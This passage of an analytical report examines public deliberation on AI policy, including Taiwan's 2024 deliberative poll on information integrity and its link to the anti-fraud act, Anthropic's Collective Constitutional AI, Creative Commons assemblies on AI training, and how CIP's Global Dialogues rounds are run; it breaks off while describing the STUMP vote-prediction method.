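Most of the recommendations were general. The Taipei groups mostly wanted AI output to be traceable and asked for regular public hearings. Participants in Tainan recommended compulsory marks on AI-made work. The closest thing to a pending decision was the minor question of how the next Ideathon should treat entries made with AI. Most groups in Taipei saw no need for a separate category, as long as entrants recorded how they had used AI. The Tainan workshop favoured separate categories based on how much of the work AI had done.

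The participants were not representative of Taiwan's population. Most had entered the Ideathon and volunteered for the workshops, and the rest were invited experts. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, 61% were men, and over 87% were under 50. The researchers acknowledged this, and warned that the workshops could not guarantee any effect on policy, which would depend on civil servants.

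In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, officials promised to use the discussions to adjust a language model. Tang later told technology companies that the process had produced a "constitutional" document of principles for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese model built on Meta's openly available Llama. This linked public input to a model more directly than OpenAI's assembly did. But neither account compares TAIDE's answers with and without the principles, so outsiders cannot tell what the public's contribution changed.

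### Who ran the 2024 poll

For 2024 the ministry changed the format and narrowed the subject to "information integrity", meaning that people can find accurate and reliable information online while still encountering a variety of ideas. In May 2024 Tang told a group of British consultants that Polis and face-to-face workshops had suited the open-ended discussions of 2023, according to a transcript on archive.tw. By 2024, Tang said, everyone knew about impersonation and misleading advertisements, including the legislators whom scammers were impersonating, and the ministry wanted quick agreement on what to do.

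The ministry chose a deliberative poll, with surveys before and after the discussions. According to Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), the ministry, its Administration for Digital Industries and the Industrial Technology Research Institute commissioned the project. The Institute of Science, Technology and Society at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University organised it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which provided the online platform.

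CIP had no stated role in running the poll. Liu, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs in *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* all name the organisers without including CIP. The ministry mentions CIP only as its partner in the wider alignment assemblies programme. CIP can reasonably claim to have helped start that programme, but the ministry and the two universities are mainly responsible for the poll's methods and their faults.

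### From 200,000 text messages to 436 people

The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to randomly generated mobile numbers. It used 111, a short number reserved for the government, so that people would know the invitation was not a scam. About 170,000 messages arrived, according to Tang, and drew 1,760 valid responses, a rate of about 1%. The organisers selected participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March, 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten, and 436 of them completed both surveys.

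Random invitations stop organisers from picking people they know, but the people who accept may still be unrepresentative. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that about 88% of participants had a college degree or more, including 35% with a postgraduate degree. The organisers also wanted 53.6% of the sample to need a computer or the internet at work, to match a 2021 estimate for Taiwan's workforce, but the actual figure was 92.7%.

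Besides the random messages, the organisers used companies and online networks to recruit digital professionals. They planned to recruit about 50, enough for five groups, but these professionals filled 12 of the 44 groups and made up 24% of the participants analysed. The published results combine them with everyone else.

The ministry weighted the answers by gender, age and region, but this weighting could not correct for education or computer use. Suppose, for example, that 88% of graduates and 66% of everyone else supported a proposal. Support would be about 85% in this sample, but about 77% in a population with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates. An eight-point difference would not overturn a majority as large as 85%, but it could easily overturn one of 55%.

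The ministry's own figures show that non-graduates were underrepresented among the 447 participants, although Tang later said the group matched the population by gender, education, residence and occupation. Tang answered the consultants' question about people without internet access by saying that the poll was about online information and that nearly everyone in Taiwan of the relevant ages is online. That may justify holding the discussion online, but it does not explain why so few non-graduates took part.

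### An afternoon with an automated moderator

Seven experts met on 6 February to advise on the reading material. The resulting handbook introduced generative AI and information integrity and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants also watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each before their discussions.

Software moderated every group. It queued speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet participants, guarded against inappropriate language and produced a live transcript. Tang later called it "basically a glorified chess clock". The ministry could therefore run 44 discussions at once without finding 44 trained facilitators. Tang put the cost of using Stanford's system at a couple of thousand US dollars. That figure excludes staff, experts and text messages, but it helps explain how the ministry could afford a method that CIP had priced at $1 million or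 more when run in person.

The groups discussed four topics in two sessions: whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how large platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards. Each group then sent two questions to a panel of experts. Participants asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, and how a government could judge what was true without suppressing free speech.

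Participants rated the event 8.0 out of 10 overall. They scored the group discussions lowest, at 7.0, and gave a similar score when asked whether their group had covered the important aspects of a topic. The average number of correct answers on the knowledge quiz rose from 3.5 to 4.0, a small gain.

### How opinions changed

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The ministry counted 6 or more as support, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as opposition. The "before" figures in the table are the final results minus the reported changes.

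| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Large fines for platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspend harmful AI systems until they are reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
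| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-made content | about 86% | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Users must label or watermark AI-made content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should correct misinformation for users who have seen it | 88.8% | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| Suspend users who seriously violate standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise AI-made content | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
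| An easy channel for reports and appeals | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| Independent civic oversight of fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms must disclose their AI algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals in the ministry's report. The ministry concluded that deliberation had made people more cautious and less extreme. This is plausible because participants also became more likely to see AI's effects on daily life as positive (up 9 points) and as negative (up 19 points). They seem to have come to understand the technology better, which may have made simple remedies less attractive.

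But the poll had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without joining the discussions, so its results cannot separate the effect of deliberation from the effects of news between the surveys or of answering the same questions twice. Tiredness could also have affected the answers. If 8% of participants picked a number at random in the second survey, support of 90% would fall to about 86%, because most of the random answers would come from people who had been in the majority. A drop of that size is enough to explain several of the smaller declines. Quiz scores improved, which suggests that people were still paying attention but does not rule out careless answers.

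The 1-point fall in support for government responsibility and the 2.6-point rise for detection, which the ministry highlighted, could easily be due to chance. If a fifth of the 436 participants switched between support and non-support, in either direction, the typical random error in the net change would be √(0.2/436), or about 2 points. The error would be larger if people in the same group influenced one another, as they were meant to. The ministry used paired t-tests, a standard way to check whether average scores have changed by more than chance would suggest, but its report doesn't give the results.

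None of this can explain the 27.5-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms, so something in the reading, the discussions or the expert session must have changed people's minds. Participants may have heard that scammers could use published algorithms to evade detection, or that companies would lose trade secrets, but the ministry offers no explanation and leaves the result out of its summary. An ordinary survey would have recorded only the initial 83% support. After one afternoon's discussion, support fell to a bare majority, which might disappear in a sample with more non-graduates.

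### Platforms or government

The first topic was presented as a choice between self-regulation and government supervision, but participants could support both in the survey. 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% (85.3 + 86.2 − 100) therefore gave primary responsibility to both, although "primary" ordinarily applies to only one party.

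The most natural interpretation is that people wanted everyone involved to do more. The figures don't show who should lead, who should pay, or whose judgment should prevail when a platform and a ministry disagree about a post. Asking participants to divide responsibility between the two, or rank them, would have come closer to answering these questions. Yet the ministry's summary gives only the platform figure, as evidence that 85% wanted platforms to strengthen self-regulation and take the lead, and Liu's account does much the same. Someone arguing for state control could quote the other figure with equal justification.

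### The meeting with technology companies

On 17 April Tang presented the results to representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full transcript is in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang asked for responses to three expectations that had kept overwhelming support:

1. Tell people when they are interacting with generative AI, and cite the sources of its answers.
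2. Temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content.
3. Attach labels, signatures or watermarks to AI-made content.

This was close to the firmer commitment that Tang had once suggested to OpenAI. It produced more detailed answers than OpenAI's two paragraphs in 2023, but most described existing policies. Google's Anita Chen explained a YouTube rule, announced the previous December, that creators must disclose realistic AI-made content. Tang asked when the penalties would begin, and Chen did not yet know. OpenAI's Teddy Lee described the information the company attached to its generated images to show their origin, and admitted a screenshot would remove it. Microsoft replied in writing because its technology chief was on a high-speed train and couldn't talk.

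Meta's Max Chen pointed out that a label shows how an image was made but not whether it is harmful, an issue the poll had not explored. For example, people can openly publish deepfakes of themselves, and an unaltered photograph can mislead. Meta therefore wanted to label AI-made content but use the same standards to remove harmful content, however it was made. The distinction matters for fraud because scammers are unlikely to label their fakes voluntarily.

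Tang also asked the companies to let Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre test their models shortly before release. One of its tests checked whether a model used Taiwan's word for "potato" or another Chinese word. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later announced that all the companies had a "positive attitude" to evaluation and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement. The transcript shows less agreement than the ministry described. Lee welcomed the idea but needed to consult colleagues, and Max Chen offered to take the centre's standards to Meta's teams. Google's representative preferred to publish documentation and raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets, though she agreed to pass on Tang's clarification that the centre wanted only to query the models. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI.

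The companies had a reason to be polite, because the ministry had become the authority for large online advertising platforms that same week. Tang told them "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", but also mentioned an upcoming anti-fraud act that would include some of the measures under discussion.

### What the anti-fraud law requires

Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July 2024. The act covers banks, telecoms companies, online games and more, but Tang links the poll to its rules for advertising platforms. Tseng and Yang summarise most of these rules in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. The ministry's report on the poll adds the draft act's rule on deepfakes.

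| Rule for advertising platforms | Closest match in the 2024 poll |
|---|---|
| Foreign platforms must appoint a legal representative in Taiwan | No proposal, but participants asked how to enforce penalties against foreign companies |
| Verify the identities of advertisers and sponsors | No proposal about advertisers |
| Disclose who published an advertisement | No proposal about advertisers |
| Remove fraudulent advertisements when the authorities request it | Suspend users who seriously violate standards (86.9%) |
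| Pay repeated fines for breaking the rules | Fines for platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI (85.5%) |
| Disclose deepfakes and other AI-made images of people in advertisements | Label AI-made content (89.7%) |

Only the last rule closely resembles something that participants voted on. The poll's four topics concerned information integrity in general, and none of its published proposals dealt with paid advertising or financial fraud. Checking who pays for an advertisement is perhaps the most important protection in the act, since it works even if a scammer uses no AI. Participants did lean towards giving every user a unique digital identity, but that identity would be anonymous, unlike the act's check on who pays for an advertisement.

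### Whether the poll shaped the law

The government was working on fraud long before the poll. The Ministry of Justice traces its strategy to guidelines issued in July 2022 and revised in May 2023, followed by amendments to five laws. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, an inquiry by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, includes the 2024 package in this sequence and reports that telecoms and online fraud cases reached a record of more than 20,000 in 2023. Platforms were already liable in some cases. In an interview PDIS published before the 2024 act passed, Tang described a recently amended law under which Facebook would have to cover a victim's losses if it had ignored a warning about the scam.

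The dates after the poll leave room for some influence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2024 | The deliberative poll |
| 17 April | Tang tells the companies about the upcoming act |
| 9 May | The Cabinet approves the bill |
| 12 July | The legislature passes it |
| 31 July | Most of the act takes effect |

The Cabinet approved the bill less than seven weeks after the poll, as part of a package that Focus Taiwan described in *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Officials could have added a clause on deepfakes in that time, but they are much less likely to have also designed rules for banks, telecoms companies and games from scratch.

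The best evidence for influence is a contemporary account from Tang, who was directly involved. At about the time the Cabinet acted, Tang told the British consultants that the poll's "three major suggestions" had entered the draft, and that officials had read the discussions on Stanford's platform while drafting. Tang also said that legislators had been asking whether the public trusted the ministry to hold Facebook to account, and were pleased with the support of more than 85%. But Tang did not list the three suggestions in that conversation. The ministry wrote in its report only that the public's views "correspond to" the draft act, which would be equally true if officials had written the draft first.

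In one later account, Tang recalls convening the assembly to respond to fraudulent advertisements and asking the public by text message what to do. In another, Tang says all three of the public's ideas survived the final vote, more than 85% of participants were happy with the "bundle of policies", and the other 15% could live with it. Tang adds that advertisements came under the law "only two months after" the assembly.

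The ministry's published results do not support this. Participants rated separate proposals the organisers had prepared, and there is no reported vote on a bundle. A rating of 0 to 4 meant opposition, not reluctant acceptance. The legislature passed the act nearly four months after the poll, so "two months" roughly matches only the Cabinet's approval.

Tang has also insisted that these were the people's ideas and not the minister's, but Tang had raised at least one of them first. Tang's summary for the companies in April included verifying content through digital signatures. Two weeks before the poll, the Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang calling for changes to the electronic signature law to make impersonation with AI harder.

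The poll most likely contributed political support for a bill that was already coming, and it may also have contributed the rule on labelling deepfakes. Labelling had come up in the ministry's consultations, first in the Polis vote, then in the Tainan workshop and then in the poll. But the idea was not new in 2024, when the big platforms were introducing their own labels. A draft of the bill from before 23 March would show whether the deepfake clause came from the public.

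### Whether the law reduced fraud

In September 2024 the ministry designated four foreign advertising platform operators that had to comply with the act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. Platforms that fail to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice can be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000), Shan (2024) reported in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*. In May 2025 the ministry was fining Meta over two advertisements. A legislator accused the ministry of being slow and lenient, and Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, replied that Meta had complied with the law in the other cases, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

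Citing official sources, Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% throughout 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". But Tang gives no starting number and does not explain how officials counted the scams. In another account, Tang applies the same percentage to "deepfake impersonation scams", which may be a different category.

Even if the number is right, the act may not account for all of the decline. Horwitz and Tham, who investigated Meta's scam advertisements for Reuters, quote the company as saying that user reports of such advertisements fell by 58% worldwide over 18 months. The decline reported for Taiwan, 94%, is much larger, but the two figures are not really comparable, because Meta's covers reports of all scam advertisements and Taiwan's covers a particular kind of fraud.

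Some of the protections also predate the act and the poll. Google began verifying advertisers worldwide in 2020 and added checks on financial advertisers in Taiwan in 2022, according to a report by 劉玟妤 for the financial news site cnyes. Yang (2025), writing for the technology site mashdigi, reported warnings that scammers were turning to private messages and posing as people their victims knew, tactics that advertising rules do not cover.

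Fraud was still a problem in Taiwan at the end of 2025. On 30 December the legislature amended the act to increase penalties and lower the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Comparing monthly counts of deepfake scams from before July 2024 with those in a country without a similar law would help to separate the act's effect from that of Meta's global efforts.

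## The assemblies with Anthropic and Creative Commons

CIP's two partners in late 2023, Anthropic and Creative Commons, write their own rules and could apply the results directly, whereas Taiwan's ministry needed a legislature to turn public input into a binding rule. Anthropic writes the principles it trains its Claude models to follow, and Creative Commons writes copyright licences that people have attached to tens of billions of works.

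### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, which together are called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults instead wrote and voted on principles in Polis. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after CIP's moderation. The researchers took the statements with the highest bridging scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, and reworded them as training instructions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

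Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The main measured difference was in bias. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, religion and disability. The two models scored about the same in language and maths. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* called the difference in bias "clear but small". Anthropic also thought that training both models on the same prompts had probably been a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts. Better-matched prompts might have produced a larger difference.

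One principle from the public process reached a released product, Claude 3, in March 2024. *The Claude 3 Model Family* says that Anthropic added an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and credits it to that process. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts, but does not mention any public process. Anthropic (2026) even described a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans as "the first time we've spoken to the general public".

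### What Creative Commons had to decide

A Creative Commons licence lets people share and reuse a work on stated conditions, such as crediting its author. AI developers collect many of these works online as training data. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that in some countries, copyright exceptions allow developers to train on a work whatever its licence requires, and that people often treat the licence itself as permission. Photos that a photographer shared for teachers to use may therefore end up training a commercial image generator.

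The assembly considered how Creative Commons should respond to the use of works under its licences to train AI. The organisation could change the licences, create a new tool, lobby governments or stay out of the matter.

Creative Commons was already consulting people about AI. In August 2023, 31 people voted on their concerns in a Polis session at Wikimania, a conference for Wikipedia and related projects, according to Creative Commons' *Dispatches from Wikimania*. Later that month, *Exploring Preference Signals for AI Training* (Stihler, 2023) discussed preference signals, an idea that outlasted the assembly. A preference signal is a standard way for people to tell AI developers how they want their work used.

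Three events followed, with different organisers and purposes:

| Date and place | Organisers | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023, Mexico City | Open Future (a European think tank) and Creative Commons | About 30 legal scholars, experts and activists | Discuss AI and copyright; draft principles for regulation |
| During the Creative Commons summit, 3–6 October 2023, Mexico City | Creative Commons, with CIP | 25 voters | Advise Creative Commons on AI training |
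| 13 February to mid-March 2024, online | Open Future, with Creative Commons and the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma | 265 voters | Test the principles on a wider group |

### The vote at the summit

Creative Commons' general counsel, its communications and technology directors, and the consultant Shannon Hong prepared the summit assembly. The voters were people already attending the summit. Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports that 25 people cast 604 votes in Polis, but also gives the number of people present and voting as 30. The voters all rejected the statement that Creative Commons should not engage with AI.

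Polis found three groups, and the organisers named them. "Moat Protectors" wanted Creative Commons to keep to its existing expertise and develop preference signals, and they opposed new licences for AI models. "AI Oversight Maximalists" supported nearly every intervention, including lobbying in the United States, which the other two groups opposed. "Equitable Benefit Seekers" wanted AI developers to get authorisation before using traditional knowledge, such as an Indigenous community's stories or designs, and to share the profits they make from openly licensed work.

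Creative Commons gives the sizes of these groups as 16%, 36% and 32%. With 25 voters, that means four, nine and eight people, with four left over. The groups are useful as a list of positions held by committed members, but the percentages are almost useless for estimating how common each position is.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* credits this assembly with producing seven principles for regulating generative AI. But Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023), which published the principles on 7 October, traces them to the workshop held before the summit and to conversations during it. Open Future's *Creative Commons Global Summit 2023* (2023) gives the same origin. The vote also makes CIP's version hard to believe, because the fifth principle would require the law to allow AI training on copyrighted works for noncommercial, public-interest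 purposes, and the four Moat Protectors were the only group to support such training. The assembly probably did not produce the principles, though it may have influenced their wording.

### The wider assembly in 2024

The second assembly asked what people in the "open movement" thought about regulating generative AI. The movement includes those who create, look after or campaign for freely shared knowledge, software and culture. The new question suited a larger group, but it no longer concerned a decision that Creative Commons could make alone, since only governments can regulate. Hong and Tarkowski (2024), in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, name the Open Knowledge Foundation, the Communia Association and Derechos Digitales as the committed audience, and thank Creative Commons as a "thought partner". CIP advised on the design.

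Creative Commons publicly invited creators, activists and "stewards" (people whose organisations maintain shared collections) to take part, and anyone interested could register. The organisers also worked through regional networks and translated the material into Spanish. Participants cast 13,327 votes, about 50 each, on 140 statements. The organisers wrote 23 of the statements and chose the other 117 from 188 that participants submitted.

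Eight of the statements came from the seven principles, because the organisers split the last one in two:

| Principle, in shortened form | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People should be able to study existing works in order to create new ones | 95% |
| We should address generative AI's effects on other rights, such as data protection | 90% |
| Governments should invest in computing that serves the public interest | 88% |
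| Governments should invest in training datasets that people manage as a commons | 87% |
| Creators and rightsholders should have ways to express preferences about AI training | 83% |
| AI developers must share their benefits with everyone who contributes to the commons | 77% |
| Community stewards should be able to give or withdraw permission to train on traditional knowledge | 61% |
| The law must allow training on copyrighted works for noncommercial, public-interest purposes | 48% |

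Five of the eight statements, representing four of the seven principles, had more than 80% support. Hong and Tarkowski mistakenly write that five of the seven principles did.

The organisers had also removed the most contentious parts of some principles. The first originally said that the law should let people study existing works "including through the use of machines". Without those words, participants were agreeing that people may learn from one another's work, which hardly anyone disputes. The original principle on preferences said that the law should go no further than a right to opt out, because requiring consent in advance would make much of the commons unavailable. The organisers left out this limit, so the 83% support for the short version does not show support for it. The statement on noncommercial training kept its contentious part, and only 48% agreed, while 16% disagreed and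 34% were unsure. Hong and Tarkowski consider this result a major shift, since open-knowledge campaigners have long sought copyright exceptions for this kind of research.

Agreement extended beyond the principles, with 72% of participants rejecting the claim that any restriction on sharing, even an ethical one, goes against the spirit of openness.

### Skeptics and interventionists

Polis sorted the 211 people who had voted on at least seven statements into two groups. The "Interventionists" (74%) thought that AI companies were exploiting creators and the commons, and supported many kinds of regulation. The "Regulatory Skeptics" were more hopeful about AI's contribution to the commons and thought copyright was the wrong tool for dealing with AI's harms. The two groups took opposite sides on whether developers should need an explicit licence to train on works whose owners reserve all rights.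 They also differed over AI-made contributions to the commons. Overall, 59% of participants saw some benefit in these contributions, but 68% wanted to keep repositories of human-made reference works.

Activists, creators and stewards each divided between the groups in similar proportions, although Hong and Tarkowski had expected them to disagree with one another. Expertise and location mattered more. About half of the self-described AI experts were Skeptics, compared with a fifth of people who said they understood AI "on some level". Of the 55 participants from the United States and Canada, 29 were Skeptics, while all 29 from Britain and Germany were Interventionists. The numbers are small, and experts may have been concentrated in North America, so it is unclear whether expertise or location made the difference. The votes also don't show whether experts were more skeptical because they knew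 more or because their work depended on AI.

### From preferences to CC signals

Creative Commons kept working on preference signals. Its *Six Insights on Preference Signals for AI Training*, written after a workshop in New York in June 2024, still called them "a possible intervention". A year later the organization launched CC signals, a project to let dataset holders choose from a few standard requests to AI developers. SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025) reported that the draft requests included contributing money or help in kind, and using the material only in open-source models. Some signals might be legally binding, but others would depend on developers' goodwill.

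Creative Commons asked for comments online and at three town halls, and planned a first test version for November 2025. The comments changed its plans, and in April 2026 it reported hearing consistently from its community that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". It had also considered rewriting the licences but decided to build new tools instead, partly because the licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and partly because the open movement was divided. Some people in the movement saw any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright as a betrayal, while others saw it as essential.

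The following month, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) described a wider aim, a "spectrum of participation" in which creators and data holders would take an active part in how AI systems use shared knowledge. On 2 and 3 November 2026, Creative Commons met other open-knowledge organisations in Chicago to refine the first legal tool. It now expects to release a test version in early 2027, according to its *cc signals*, which is more than a year later than planned.

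Creative Commons does not mention the assembly in its launch announcement, *Introducing CC Signals* (2025), or in its explanation of the change of course. The announcement credits "years of consultation and analysis", which could include the assembly. The idea did not begin with the assembly, since Stihler had written about preference signals five weeks before the summit. At most, the assembly encouraged Creative Commons to pursue an option it was already exploring, which two of the three groups at the summit supported.

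The assembly might have been more useful as a warning. The disagreement that Creative Commons described in 2026 closely resembles the one between Skeptics and Interventionists in 2024. But participants had voted on a statement about whether creators should be able to express preferences, which left open whether developers would have to obey them. The objection that changed the project came when people had an actual proposal to criticise.

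### Whom each group can speak for

A survey company recruited Anthropic's participants to match American adults by age, gender, income and region, but could not do the same for race. The organisers then admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in pilots had submitted confused, off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and the screening required more than having heard of it. The public constitution is reasonable evidence of what Americans who were already following AI could agree on, but not of the views of Claude's users in other countries, or of Americans who had paid AI little attention and would still be affected by it.

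Creative Commons has no defined population to match its respondents against. More than 22,000 people belonged to its Slack workspace alone, and nobody has a full list of the open movement's members. The 2024 percentages therefore describe only the 265 people who responded, and they could have been considerably different if another network had passed on the invitation.

Those 265 people had relevant knowledge and a direct interest in the outcome. Of those who answered the background questions, 91% used open licences for their own work at least occasionally. Creative Commons also depends on people like them, because its licences matter only if creators choose to use them. A third of this group was unsure whether copyright law needs an exception for noncommercial AI training, so most members of a general sample would have to guess. The assembly is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which arguments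 and objections Creative Commons has to answer, but not to how many people hold each view.

Creative Commons' choices also affect people outside its community, most clearly in the case of traditional knowledge. Of the participants, 61% thought community stewards should control its use in AI training. Nearly four in five participants whose location is known lived in Europe or North America, and the organisers did not ask whether participants belonged to a community that holds traditional knowledge. Members of those communities could reasonably object to open-licensing advocates voting on whether the communities' consent is needed.

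## How a Global Dialogues round is run

Each alignment assembly needed its own host, decision and design, and the largest ones each drew participants from a single country. In late 2024 CIP began testing a standing process for asking people around the world new questions at regular intervals. It runs these Global Dialogues with the companies Remesh, which provides the online discussion platform, and Prolific, which recruits and pays research participants. The Global Dialogues launched publicly at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

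### Why CIP wanted a recurring process

Cost was one reason, since an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million, and few organisations could afford to repeat either several times a year. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) accepts that these formats "offer depth", but describes its first pilot as 10 to 100 times cheaper. CIP doesn't state a price, but $100,000 to $200,000 would fit, as that is 10% of the cost of a poll and 1% to 2% of the cost of a $10 million assembly.

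Payments to participants are probably a small part of this. Konya, Schirch and colleagues ran three projects on Remesh for OpenAI's grant programme, each with 1,500 to 1,600 Americans (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). Recruitment cost about $9,500 to $12,000 per project. They paid participants $12 to $15 an hour, and at that rate half an hour from 1,000 people would cost $6,000 to $7,500 before fees.

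CIP compares Global Dialogues with in-person events, which makes the saving look larger. The small-group discussions in Taiwan's 2024 poll took place online, and Tang says the software cost only a couple of thousand dollars. A similar poll across 60 countries would cost more because it would need separate groups for each language and time zone, but it would still be a fairer comparison than a meeting that people have to fly to.

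The other reason was speed. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, said that AI was changing the world "at a pace we can't even keep up with" and that CIP wanted a broad range of opinions fast. Her comments appear in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's website. It is the fullest public account of how a round works, but Prolific published it to attract customers.

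Konya, who works at Remesh, and a co-author from CIP had a much larger aim. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical table of preferences with a row for every human being, and calls for a "universally legitimate will of humanity signal" that anyone could use. Global Dialogues looks like a small first attempt at such a table, with about 1,000 rows at a time.

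CIP was supposed to start an assembly with a choice that some organisation had yet to make, but a Global Dialogue can go ahead without one. On its *Global Dialogues* page, CIP lists five ways to take part, the easiest of which is to submit a question. It still invites organisations to become a committed audience, but lists this last, as the most demanding option.

### Preparing the questions

CIP asks a core set of questions in every round to track changes in opinion. It also writes scenarios in which people judge a specific situation or trade-off. In the pilot, for example, CIP asked whether people would give up benefits such as health advances to keep any single actor from dominating AI. The remaining questions come from partners, including research laboratories, AI companies, charities and governments.

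CIP compares the partner questions to a shared rocket launch, in which several customers put their cargo on one vehicle. It helps partners with the wording and also offers rounds devoted to a single partner's topic, such as AI and faith or communication between species. Involving partners spreads the cost and gives them a reason to read the results. It also lets a company help decide what the public is asked about its own products, so CIP would need to publish who submitted each question for readers to judge the wording fairly.

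According to Banks, the questions are then put into seven languages through a mixture of machine translation and human adaptation. The pilot used eight. The first round also had a trial with 20 people to check the timing, the question order and the connection between Prolific and Remesh. A trial that small can reveal a broken link or an overlong session, but not much about the translations, since 20 people spread over seven languages is about three per language.

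### Filling the quotas

Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each a share of the sample equal to its share of the world's population. Southeast Asia has about 8.5% of the world's people, so it gets about 85 of 1,000 places. In regions where Prolific has many members, it also sets quotas by sex and country. In regions where it has few members, people from any country in the region can take the places, first come, first served. The regional totals alone do not show how closely the sample matches the world's population.

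Prolific's staff watch the quotas while the round is open. If a region is filling slowly, they advertise the study there again, message members directly or give the spare places to other regions. They report to CIP twice a week. Banks says the whole process, from designing the questions to seeing preliminary results, takes one to two weeks on average.

### A session on Remesh

A session lasts about 30 minutes, though CIP gives a range of 15 to 60. Participants answer questions about themselves, then work through a sequence of messages, ordinary poll questions and open questions. The pilot had forty questions, which allows an average of 45 seconds each in a 30-minute session.

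Remesh differs from ordinary survey software in how it handles open questions. A participant first types an answer, then sees some of the answers other people have written. The participant votes on whether they agree with a single answer and on which of two answers they prefer. Remesh translates the answers, so a Spanish speaker may be voting on a translation of something written in Arabic.

The next step depends on whether the session is live. When everyone takes part at the same time, participants see what share of the group agreed with them and a selection of answers that represents the range of views. The moderator can drop the planned questions to follow up on a surprising answer. Konya and colleagues explain in their account of the policy projects that when people join at different times, they vote on earlier participants' answers but don't see the group's results. This is easier to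 organise, they write, but loses the "convergent feedback loop" of a live session.

Banks describes the Global Dialogues as live, but participants seem to arrive over several days. The process involves watching completions, reopening places and reporting twice a week, and it would be hard to gather 1,000 people from Lagos to Jakarta in the same half-hour. If many take part at different times, they see only a handful of other people's answers and never learn what the whole group thought.

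CIP publishes the data for others to use. In 2025 it ran a competition, the Global Dialogues Challenge, whose entrants turned the answers into research papers, games, visualisations and tests of AI models.

### Filling in the missing votes

If 1,000 people each write one answer to a question, there are a million possible votes on those answers, and each person can cast only a few. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) used published data from three Remesh discussions of American politics, each with about 308 participants. Participants cast an average of 15 to 25 votes each, about 2% of the possible votes in each discussion, and a model predicted the rest.

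The method behind these predictions is called STUMP. Konya, Qiu and colleagues, in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced it in 2022 as a combination of a language model and a latent factor model, which looks for a few hidden dimensions that explain how people vote. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, *e*, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
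2. A table of weights, *W*, reduces that list to a shorter one that captures what matters for agreement.
3. Each participant also gets a short list, *u*, which starts at random. The software adjusts *u* and *W* until they reproduce the votes that people actually cast.
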